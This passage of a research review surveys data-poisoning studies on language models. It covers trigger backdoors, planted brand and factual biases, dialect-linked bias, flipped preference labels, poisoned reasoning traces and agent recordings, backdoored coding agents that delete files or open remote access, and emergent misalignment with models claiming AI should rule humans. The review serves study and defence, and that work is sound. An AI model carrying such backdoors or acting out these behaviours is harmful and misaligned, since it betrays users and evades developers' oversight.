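This agrees with the explanation that a trigger resists dilution because few clean examples bear on the same thing. A made-up trigger would be an extreme case, since adding clean text never adds examples that contain it. But the theory does not cover that case, because its clean examples are spread evenly over all the parameters. It also relates the poison rate only to the quality of ordinary text, so it does not predict how often a backdoor works or how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs.

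In both regimes, the damage to ordinary text shrinks as the poisoning rate falls. With q = 2, making the poison a hundred times rarer reduces the damage tenfold in the high-dimensional regime and a hundredfold with ample data. A fixed number of poisoned documents should therefore do less general harm as corpora grow, even if it can still implant a narrow backdoor. Campaigns such as Poison Fountain would have to keep adding documents to maintain the same level of general harm.

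Applying the theory to real language models takes further assumptions. Halder and colleagues treat the length of training as a kind of cutoff, because a model can learn weaker patterns in a longer run. They assume that the remaining error on clean data falls as T^(−b) over training time T and that the poison's influence grows as T^g. From this they derive an exponent of 2b/(b+g), which lies between 1 and 2 when b is larger than g. In larger models, they expect the exponent to move from about 1 towards this value. In smaller models, where the mismatch between training and evaluation data seems to matter more, they expect it to fall from 1 towards 0. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing, especially at low poison rates.

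### Do larger models learn poison faster?

Model size could also explain why the count stayed the same. If dilution weakens an attack but larger models learn from fewer examples, the two effects might roughly cancel when models and data grow together.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, studied the effect of model size. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. The poisoned examples in each dataset taught compliance with harmful requests, hostility towards Joe Biden, or a backdoor that put security flaws into code. After five passes through the data, larger models had generally learned more of the harmful compliance and the political bias. The backdoor results showed the same trend, but it was not statistically significant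 (p = 0.13).

Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, was an exception. Its larger versions learned less of the harmful compliance and political bias than its smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may be because of distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger one, or because the smallest version was unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the relationship with size was significant for all three behaviours after five passes.

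Every dataset had 5,000 examples, so a higher count always meant a higher rate, and this experiment can't show whether the count or the rate matters. But other work supports the effect of model size. Wei and colleagues' larger model memorised text after fewer repeats. Hu and colleagues gave models of three sizes the same corpus with the same amount of poison, and attack success rose with model size in every configuration. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that greater model size may have helped the attacker in their experiments.

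The distinction matters because many developers now train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The largest version of Olmo 3 was trained on more than 100. A smaller model trained on a huge corpus would get the full effect of dilution without the faster learning of a large model. Souly and colleagues found no loss of effect when they doubled the usual data, but this reached only 40 tokens per parameter. So there is good evidence that developers can't protect a model by making it and its corpus larger together, but it is less certain that 250 documents would be enough to poison a small model trained on trillions of tokens.

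### Comparing the studies in tokens

The smallest amounts of poison that worked in three pretraining studies look similar when converted to tokens:

| Study | Poison | Share of corpus | When measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 420,000 tokens | 0.00016% of 260 billion | End of pretraining | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 1 million tokens | 0.001% of 100 billion | After post-training | Gibberish after the trigger |
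| Hu and colleagues | About 500,000 tokens | 0.0005% of 100 billion | After post-training | Planted command on 1.4% of prompts |

The similarity is partly a coincidence. Souly and colleagues measured their backdoor before any post-training, while the other two studies measured only the effects that remained afterward. Hu and colleagues' result comes from a single training run and allows 32 attempts per prompt. Their documents were also shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so their 2,500 documents contained a similar number of tokens to Souly and colleagues' 250. No experiment has established whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters more, though the packing effect suggests that many short documents in different batches might have a larger effect than a few long ones.

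The figures also aren't all minimums. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough. The other figures are the lowest rates at which researchers reported an effect, and lower rates might also have worked.

### Would a complex behaviour need more poison?

The strongest reason to doubt that 250 applies generally is that the behaviours were simple. Writing gibberish takes no skill, Pythia could already produce some German, and Llama could already answer the harmful requests it had been trained to refuse. The poison only had to connect a trigger with something the model could do. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more data.

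Bowen and colleagues' tests of OpenAI's models give some evidence that they do. With at most 100 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all learned a strong bias against Biden. Most of the OpenAI models did not learn the coding backdoor, which required them to respond to a detail in the request by writing working code with a particular flaw. Only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree, at the highest dose. The researchers scored the two behaviours differently, so the comparison is rough.

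Hu and colleagues' planted command was also harder to produce than gibberish, because the agent had to reproduce a specific string in a conversation format absent from the poison. Their low success rate at 500,000 tokens might reflect this difficulty, losses during post-training, or both. Success also depended heavily on the trigger and how the documents presented it. With poison at 0.1% of the corpus, it ranged from 0% to 92.7% in the finished 4-billion-parameter agent. The command was still a fixed string, and Hu and colleagues did not test harmful actions that adapt to the situation, such as inserting a different flaw into each program.

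A complex behaviour could need far more than 250 poisoned documents, but that number still might not depend on the size of the corpus. Hu and colleagues always used 100 billion tokens, so their runs can't show whether poisoning an agent depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus. If it depends on the number, even a much larger requirement might not stop a determined attacker. Based on Graf and colleagues' estimate for web comments, an attacker would have to try about 1.9 million pages to poison 2,500. If the attacker instead had to poison 0.1% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, they would need millions of poisoned documents and would have to try billions of pages.

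## Can poisoned data bias a model without any trigger?

Poisoned text can bias a model without a trigger, but honest text on the same subject dilutes its effect. In the counting model above, the bias depends on how the number of poisoned documents, k, compares with the number of clean ones, m. For the capital of France, m is very large, so 250 poisoned documents should barely change the answer.

Further training on clean text about other subjects seems to do little to weaken false answers a model has learned. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, taught false capitals to models from Alibaba's open Qwen family, then trained them further on text that didn't mention those countries. The number of test answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on true statements about the same countries suppressed the false answers.

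Researchers measure an untriggered bias by training a second model on the same data without the poison and comparing the two, since there is no trigger to add or remove. An outside auditor of a commercial model has no unpoisoned version to compare it with and doesn't know which subjects to ask about. The attacker may not need a strong effect, because the bias reaches every user. Changing the answer in a few per cent of conversations could be worthwhile if millions of people ask the question.

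### Planted comparisons in pretraining data

Zhang and colleagues tested planted brands and facts in an experiment they call "belief manipulation", alongside three triggered attacks. They trained models in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, about 5% of the data used to train the original OLMo models. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then turned the models into assistants using clean public data, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO.

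To plant and test the bias, the researchers wrote 50 comparisons between products and 50 between facts. They chose at random which product to favour, for example Netflix over Amazon Prime Video. One of the false factual claims was that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For each comparison, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with one answer that agreed with the planted claim and one that contradicted it. Forty of these questions were added to the poisoned data as short chats, and the other ten were used for testing. The chats copied the conversation formats of five existing assistants, all different from the format the finished models used.

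After post-training, the poisoned models ranked the planted answer above its opposite more often than the unpoisoned models did. This held for both products and facts, with no clear relation to model size. Zhang and colleagues also give an example of the bias in generated text. Texas is over 60% larger than California, but when they asked a poisoned, post-trained 7-billion-parameter model whether Texas was larger, it answered that Texas was slightly smaller and gave invented areas for both states.

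The poisoned data for each comparison was much less than 0.1% of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models for each type of attack, so the 100 comparisons apparently shared one budget of 100 million tokens, or about a million tokens (0.001% of the corpus) each.

### How to read a likelihood preference

Suppose that, after a question about printers, a model assigns a probability of three in a trillion to a sentence favouring HP and two in a trillion to the same sentence favouring Epson. The test counts this as a success for HP, although a user would almost certainly get some other sentence.

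Comparing two sentences that differ only in the order of the names largely cancels out the effects of length and style, so the test can detect a preference too weak to show in a handful of conversations. The resulting percentage is the share of test questions on which the planted answer ranks higher. A rise from 52% to 71% means the ranking has changed on about 19 of every 100 questions. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model recommends the brand to 71% of the people who ask.

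### Brand preferences from planted comments

Graf and colleagues used the same kind of test to find out what hostile web comments would do once in the training data. They chose three pairs from Zhang and colleagues' list and favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions and answers with varied reasons, such as safety, cost or comfort. They used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing.

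They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Olmo 3's data, at about 40 tokens per parameter. Poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples. The table shows how far the poison moved the preference for the planted brand, in percentage points, compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size. The figures are averages over the three pairs, with poison written as a chat between a user and an assistant.

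| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

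Before fine-tuning, the effect at the highest poisoning rate was about 19 points at every model size. At the lowest rate, the effect grew with model size, but so did the amount of poison, because larger models were trained on larger corpora. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both trained on somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences moved by 9.5 and 11.1 points, respectively. With ten times as much poison, they moved by 18.6 and 17.6 points. Diluting the same amount of poison tenfold therefore made little difference, much as in the experiments with triggers. The larger model's faster learning could again be hiding some effect of dilution.

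This is surprising for a company as widely discussed as Boeing. One possible explanation is that m counts only the clean text that competes with the planted answer. Many web pages discuss Boeing and Airbus, but probably few contain a question about which planes pilots prefer, followed by one of the two names. An attacker could therefore still target many specific questions about a famous subject.

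The highest rate, 0.1%, is unrealistic for web comments. If each text was about 50 tokens, the 1.3-billion-parameter model would have trained on more than a million poisoned texts at that rate, with each of the 40 originals repeated about 26,000 times. Deduplicating passages would probably remove most of these copies. At 0.001%, the total is about 10,000 texts, and by the HalfLife estimate an attacker would have to try to poison roughly 8 million pages to place that many.

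Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect. The 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its shift at the highest poisoning rate, and the two largest models kept less than 15%. Their remaining shifts no longer rose with the poisoning rate, so some of what was left could be noise. The format of the poison also affected how much of the shift remained. Graf and colleagues also tested texts labelled "Q" and "A" and texts with no labels, which would be harder for a filter to recognise. At a rate of 0.1%, all three formats moved the base models by 17 to 21 points. After fine-tuning, the labelled formats still moved the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 2.6 and 2.2 points, while the unlabelled one had no measurable effect (−0.3).

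Part of this fading may come from a change in test format. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the format of its poison, but tested the fine-tuned models in a chat format that the poison had not used. A preference could remain in the weights but show up less in the new format. Users of a finished assistant see only the chat format, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for them.

These results seem hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, who planted preferences that survived both fine-tuning and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their dose per comparison was similar to the lowest that Graf and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison in five chat formats, which may have helped the preference carry over to a sixth. They also used different post-training data. Neither study isolates the cause of the difference, and it isn't safe to extend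 the downward trend in Graf and colleagues' table to larger models.

### From rankings to what the model writes

Tian and Rizoiu tested whether a ranking predicts behaviour. They trained eight models of 500 million to 48 billion parameters on 1,000 false statements about the capital of each chosen country. In a ranking test like the ones above, the models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time.

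They then used the models' knowledge in a guessing game. A program listed eight cities and asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital was one of four named cities. The program then picked the city that best fitted the answers. It picked the false capital in 2.7–21.3% of games, only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on the same number of true statements. The program could correct for one wrong answer out of seven, but this does not explain the whole gap. On single questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest poisoned model leaned towards the false side 42.4% of the time, compared with 27–29% for clean models.

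A ranking can also miss an effect of poisoning. With 500 false statements, the smallest model still ranked the true capital first in 15 of 33 cases. In those cases, clean training had made the true answer about 98 million times as probable per token as the false one, and poisoning cut that ratio to 1.16. In three model families, some models wrote the false capital when the true one ranked higher, but the reverse never happened.

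Tian and Rizoiu also examined free writing, using real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that more than 180 people had been arrested for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a Qwen model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens, and asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Arson arrests appeared in 15 of its 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that didn't mention arson.

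Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so searching for the false figure would have missed most of them. In a further experiment, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but described "arrests for arson" led to false arrest claims in 58.3% of answers. Passages with the inflated number but accurate legal wording led to none. So a model can pick up a misleading account from text whose figures are correct. However, the share of misleading text was more than a thousand times Graf and colleagues' lowest rate, and the model saw that text at the end of training, so these percentages are weak evidence of what a few posts scattered through a pretraining corpus would do.

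Evidence from medicine involves a much lower poisoning rate. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025) inserted AI-written medical misinformation into the Pile. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. Tian and Rizoiu note that clinicians judged the models' writing without knowing which model produced it, so this result concerns text that a reader could see.

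Common medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models, so the team built a checker that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation, but this figure does not measure how often it flagged sound advice.

Benchmarks can also make poisoned data look more harmful than it is. After training on Tian and Rizoiu's false capitals, one 9-billion-parameter model scored 4.4 points lower on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects. Training on true capitals lowered its score almost as much. The false content accounted for only 0.3 points of the drop, which was within the range of chance.

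### Bias that depends on the user's dialect

An attacker could also make a model treat some users worse than others. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned small assistant models on ordinary instructions mixed with poisoned examples, which paired requests in African American Vernacular English with replies built on racist stereotypes. The dialect is technically a trigger, but people who write in it would set off the behaviour in every conversation without knowing that anything was wrong.

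Abbas and colleagues used a classifier to score the toxicity of the replies. Adding 200 poisoned examples to 15,000 clean ones raised the score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.6 to 66.1 for requests in the dialect, and from 0.3 to 7.4 for the same requests in standard American English. They also had GPT-4o judge the replies, and it found racial stereotypes in replies from models with low toxicity scores. A developer who relied on a toxicity filter could therefore miss much of the harm.

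The size of the effect is very uncertain, however. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 5.3 without poison, 16.6 with 50 poisoned examples added to the 15,000 clean ones, and 1.5 with 100 added. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but the larger Llama scored higher in only three of the six poisoned conditions. These inconsistencies suggest that chance differences between training runs strongly affected the scores. The experiment is reasonable evidence that poison can attach a bias to a dialect, but it only weakly indicates how many examples that takes.

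### How much honest text counters a false claim?

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the balance between true and false text. They continued pretraining Qwen models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on a corpus about just 52 questions, such as which animal runs fastest. Each passage gave either the right answer or a plausible wrong one, in the style of a news report, forum post, encyclopedia entry or similar text.

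When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the planted answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% false, they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55% of the time, peaking at about 64% in the largest model. Unclear answers stayed at roughly 25–35% throughout, so the poison mostly replaced correct answers rather than making the models less certain. Planted answers appeared less often in the models' output than in the passages, probably because the models had already learned the correct answers in earlier pretraining.

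Because the corpus contained only the 52 questions, these percentages correspond to the attacker's share of the text on one subject, k / (k + m), and are not comparable with the poison rates in pretraining studies. An attacker could write a large share of the text on a small subject while adding very little to the whole corpus. If a product had only 200 reviews in a corpus of 3 billion documents, another 200 would make up half of the reviews and less than 0.00001% of the documents.

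### Are obscure subjects easier to bias?

This arithmetic suggests that an attacker could more easily bias a model about a little-known company than about a famous one. The evidence is mixed, partly because obscurity could help in two ways. There is less clean text about an obscure subject to compete with the poison, and the model may also start with a weaker bias for or against it.

The best support comes from research that implants false facts to test whether developers could use the technique for AI safety. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 generated documents for each of 24 false facts, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. When the researchers challenged the false claims, the model held on well to those about events after its original training data ended, which no earlier text contradicted.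 Claims that conflicted with basic knowledge were fragile. For example, a model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Implants worked better when the original model had assigned the false version a higher probability before training. This prior probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between facts (r² near 0.6). It did not depend only on how obscure a fact was. Some of the false claims about recent events were plausible from the start because the researchers had picked surprising events and then denied that they happened. Wide coverage did not always protect a fact, either. Most cake recipes give an oven temperature of about 350°F, yet Slocum and colleagues trained a Qwen model to accept 450°F as the standard. In one answer, the model acknowledged the usual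 advice but still chose the higher figure.

Churina and colleagues found the opposite. Concrete, common facts shifted most, while specialised facts and those tied to a particular date were more stable. The training corpus gave all the questions similar exposure, so the experiment could test whether a model's prior knowledge protects it, but not whether honest text in the same corpus does. The choice of wrong answer may matter more than how well known the fact is. For example, one of the questions that shifted most often was what hockey players hit, where the correct answer was "puck" and the planted answer was "ball". Some of the poisoned passages described street hockey, where players do use a ball.

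None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would keep the poison fixed and vary the number of clean documents about the subject. Graf and colleagues used only famous companies, and Zhang and colleagues mostly used well-known facts and brands. Their results show that fame alone does not protect a subject, but neither study included a group of obscure subjects for comparison. For now, there is better evidence for predicting a false claim's success from its prior plausibility than from its subject's obscurity.

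Graf and colleagues argue that an attacker could more easily fill a large share of the training data for a language with little text on the web, though they did not test this. Poisoning the data in a major language instead may not reliably plant the same answers in other languages. When Churina and colleagues trained models on poisoned English data and asked them the same questions in Russian, correct answers became rarer, as they had in English, but the models gave unclear answers more often than the planted one.

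## What can poisoned fine-tuning data implant?

Graf and colleagues planted bias in their models by poisoning the pretraining data, but clean fine-tuning removed most of it. An attacker who can poison the fine-tuning data doesn't face that obstacle. They can also target behaviour that developers teach at this stage, such as refusing dangerous requests or operating a computer.

### Who can reach the data

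Developers pay contractors to write example answers and to judge which of two answers is better, so a dishonest contractor can submit poisoned work. Many developers also use public datasets compiled by strangers. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) lists six popular collections of worked solutions, and the most popular has about 76,000 downloads a month.

Developers often train a cheap agent by recording a stronger one as it uses websites and software tools, then fine-tuning the cheap model on the recordings. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues point out in *Malice in Agentland* (2025) that whoever controls one of those websites or tools can influence the recordings without access to the dataset.

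Someone can also fine-tune an open model on poisoned data and publish the result as an improvement. People who download it get the weights but not the training examples. The publisher controls the whole training run, so this is model poisoning in Fendley and colleagues' terms. In the post *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that both poisoned datasets and poisoned ready-made models can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

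Each poisoned example has more influence in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Developers often train on the same fine-tuning examples several times, and they usually calculate the loss only on the assistant's side of the conversation, so a poisoned example directly trains the model's replies or actions. The examples also use the format in which people will use the finished model, whereas behaviour planted in pretraining has to carry over to a new format. In addition, less training on clean data follows fine-tuning than follows pretraining. Poisoned examples can also make up a larger share of the data. A hundred of them are 2.5% of a fine-tuning set of 4,000, but only about 0.000003% of the documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the count matters more than the share, so this difference exaggerates the attacker's advantage.

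### Instructions and refusals

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues poisoned the requests and answers used for supervised fine-tuning. About 100 examples were enough to make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative across many tasks. If the phrase is a person's name, the model is in effect biased against that person, with no separate trigger needed.

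In more recent experiments, researchers mostly try to switch off a model's refusals. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. They poisoned 2% of these refusals by adding a trigger to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. The models then complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and almost none that didn't.

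Two per cent of the refusals is 90 examples, which is less than 0.4% of the whole dataset and about as many as Souly and colleagues needed with GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, Sanderson and colleagues measured the 90% figure before preference training, which most assistants also go through.

### How flipped preferences corrupt a reward model

In the older form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use labellers' choices between answers to train a reward model that gives each answer a score. For a request x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the loss is:

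L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the first answer is better.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) showed that a labeller could use this step to implant a backdoor. The attacker adds a trigger to some requests and swaps the labels, marking the harmful answer as the better one. Suppose the reward model scores the harmless answer two points higher. The loss is then 0.13 for a correct label and 2.13 for a swapped one. The swapped label also changes the scores about seven times as strongly, because the size of the change is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave the label. As with a made-up trigger in pretraining, clean data does not directly contradict what the model learns from the swapped labels.

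Users never talk to the reward model. Its scores matter only when developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, often with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). PPO usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model that supervised fine-tuning produced. If training reached the best possible balance between score and penalty, the probability of each answer would be:

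P(y | x) ∝ P₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

P₀ is the probability before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The scores therefore multiply P₀. If the corrupted reward model scores a harmful answer above a refusal by 5β, the odds of the harmful answer are multiplied by about 150. An answer that the model initially gave one time in 10,000 rises to only about 1.5%, while one that it gave one time in ten rises to 94%. In practice the rarer answer is even harder to implant, because PPO learns from answers that the model writes during training, and the model may never write that one.

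DPO removes this obstacle because it trains the language model directly on the pairs. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found DPO more vulnerable to poisoned preferences than PPO. The newer kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each result, uses no preference labels, so Sanderson and colleagues consider it robust to this attack.

### What a second poisoned stage adds

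Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training with either DPO or PPO cut the success of their refusal attack to almost zero. They then poisoned the preference data too, with the same trigger. The table shows the results for the smallest Qwen3 model after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

| Poisoned refusals | Flipped preference pairs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
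| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| None | 2% | 100% |

Poisoned refusals had no visible effect alone, but adding them at a rate of 0.5% (about 22 examples) let the attacker reach 100% with fewer flipped pairs. Sanderson and colleagues describe the third and fourth rows as two ways to use the same 1.5% poisoning budget, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so the two attacks use different numbers of examples. The gain over flipping preferences alone is also modest.

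Combining the attacks made more difference with PPO. Flipping 5% of the pairs had almost no effect alone, but it worked in the larger models when the attacker had also poisoned the refusals. The formula above would predict this, because poisoning the refusals makes harmful answers likely enough for the model to write some during training, and the corrupted reward model then reinforces them. Even the combined attack failed on the smallest model.

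Sanderson and colleagues call this pattern the "single-attacker illusion", because testing one stage at a time makes each attack look negligible. That claim is fair for PPO but too strong for DPO, where flipped preferences alone succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Two attackers gain much less if they don't coordinate. When Sanderson and colleagues used a different trigger in each stage, the triggers acted separately, and the first trigger's effect was small after DPO and undetectable after PPO. They also trained Llama with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then PPO. DPO on clean data largely suppressed the backdoor from supervised fine-tuning, and poisoned preferences in the PPO stage did not restore it.

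### Reasoning traces

Many current models write out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers can teach this by fine-tuning on worked solutions, which often run to thousands of tokens and take a lot of effort to check. Chaudhari and colleagues altered the working in 10 of 1,000 solutions but left the questions and correct final answers unchanged, so a developer who checked only the answers would have found nothing wrong.

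Chaudhari and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on this data. It recommended an invented chemistry textbook in 79% of its answers to questions about chemistry study materials, and never in answers on other subjects. A second version of the poisoned data taught the model a false rule about aromaticity, a basic property of certain ring-shaped molecules. The rule appeared in 43% of relevant answers. They suggest that it appeared less often than the textbook because it conflicted with correct chemistry the model had learned in pretraining.

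The researchers also used the chemistry solutions to influence advice about online privacy. In 69% of its answers, the model recommended a particular VPN service, which hides a user's internet traffic, and in 22% it exaggerated the anonymity that VPNs provide. In a programming test, poisoning 200 of 20,000 solutions made a model use an unverified software library in 98% of its programs for one kind of task. An attacker who published malicious code under that library's name could then reach the people who ran those programs.

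Chaudhari and colleagues emphasise that their test questions covered tasks absent from the training data. This is true of the training questions, but the altered working already linked the promoted product, a VPN, to the target subject, chemistry. Still, the experiment shows that a reviewer who reads only a dataset's questions and answers can't tell which subjects it will affect.

The poisoned model was also better at reasoning than the original model. Its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 78.0% to 88.2%, and its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 39.4% to 51.0%. The useful solutions in the dataset probably caused the improvement, since benchmark scores stayed about the same at different poison rates. A developer who chose datasets by benchmark results would have had good reason to use this one.

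### Recorded agent sessions

Boisvert and colleagues first directly poisoned agent traces, which record what an agent saw and did at each step. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 4,000 clean traces of customer service for an online shop, plus poisoned traces in which an agent sent private information to an outside server when a trigger appeared. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned traces, worked in 1% of tests with 80, and worked in 97% with 100. The poisoned agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as one trained on clean data.

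Such a sudden jump probably depends on the details of the training run, so 100 is unlikely to be a general threshold. In a second test, with about 45,000 recorded steps of web browsing, the attack first had an effect at 225 poisoned samples and reached 99% at 454. The attack took more poisoned samples on this larger dataset, but the task, trigger and format also differed, so it's unclear whether dilution was the reason.

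The kind of trigger mattered a great deal. At a poison rate of 5%, a web trigger made of ordinary language worked 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length worked 8.4%. The counting model in the section on quantity would not predict this, because a random string has no competition from clean text. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that random strings are hard to learn because they lack the patterns of natural language. Web pages are also full of meaningless identifiers, so the model may have trouble telling a random trigger apart from them.

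Their third experiment poisoned the websites and tools instead of the recordings. While collecting training data, a strong agent encountered a hidden instruction and obeyed it, which produced a recording of the harmful action. These recordings made up 5% of the customer-service data and 2.3% of the web data. The web recordings also had to pass two rounds of checks by other models. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller agents on the collected data.

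Before this training, the same hidden instruction worked on the smaller agents 17% of the time in customer service and 41% on the web. Afterwards, it worked 100% of the time in customer service and 92% on the web. A prompt injection that affected one agent's session had therefore become a lasting weakness in another agent's weights. The poisoning makes prompt injection more reliable, but the attacker still has to place the instruction where a smaller agent will read it.

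### Does the backdoor work on unfamiliar tasks?

Boisvert and colleagues trained and tested their customer-service agent in the same simulated shop. Results from coding agents suggest that testing an agent where it was trained can make a backdoor look more dangerous than it would be elsewhere. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) played the role of someone who publishes a poisoned model. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 solved programming tasks, then tested them on similar tasks and on five real open-source projects.

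With at most 10% as many poisoned recordings as clean ones, the backdoor never worked in the real projects, although it sometimes worked on the familiar tasks. At 25%, it worked in 33–63% of tests on the real projects and at least 86% of the time on familiar tasks. At 50%, it worked in 84–95% of tests on the real projects. So about 240 poisoned recordings were too few to affect new projects, and reliable success took about 1,200. A publisher can easily add that many, but a contractor who supplies a small part of a dataset probably can't.

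Depending on the version of the attack, the agent deleted the user's files, leaked the user's commands or opened the computer to remote control. It almost never did these things without the trigger. An agent runs inside a program that passes it files and carries out its commands, and the backdoor also worked, though less often, in programs that hadn't been used to record the training data. In the program that had been used, the attack worked 97% of the time for the smaller model and 91% for the larger one. The figures were 74% and 77% in a second program, and 37% and 63% in a third. This matters for how far a poisoned model could spread, because its publisher can't choose which program a victim will use.

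The fine-tuning also made the models worse at ordinary programming. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software bugs, fell from 42.9% to 38.1%. Syros and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the original rather than with one fine-tuned on clean recordings, so the poison may not have caused the drop. They cite earlier work in which clean fine-tuning lowered similar models' scores by about five points.

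### Narrow training, broad effects

In early 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time, sometimes saying that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, the team reported rates of up to 50% in some models.

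Controls by Betley and colleagues showed that flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that neither secure code nor insecure code that the user had requested for teaching had the same effect. The model seems to have learned something from the apparent intent behind the answers. The researchers also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a trigger was present, and it gave hostile answers to other questions only with the trigger too. An attacker could therefore hide such a broad change from ordinary safety tests.

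A recent explanation is that the training strengthens a harmful character that the model already learned to imitate in pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this by examining activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. Four unrelated kinds of harmful training data shared a small set of activation patterns that the model contained before any fine-tuning. Removing these patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never had the harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Because both interventions changed behaviour as expected, they are better evidence than a correlation would be.

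*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that the model doesn't simply learn to write bad code because general misalignment is a more stable solution than narrow misalignment and achieves a lower loss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) give some support to this. They tried different learning schedules but had no clear success in finding a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They could also use a model's activations from before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

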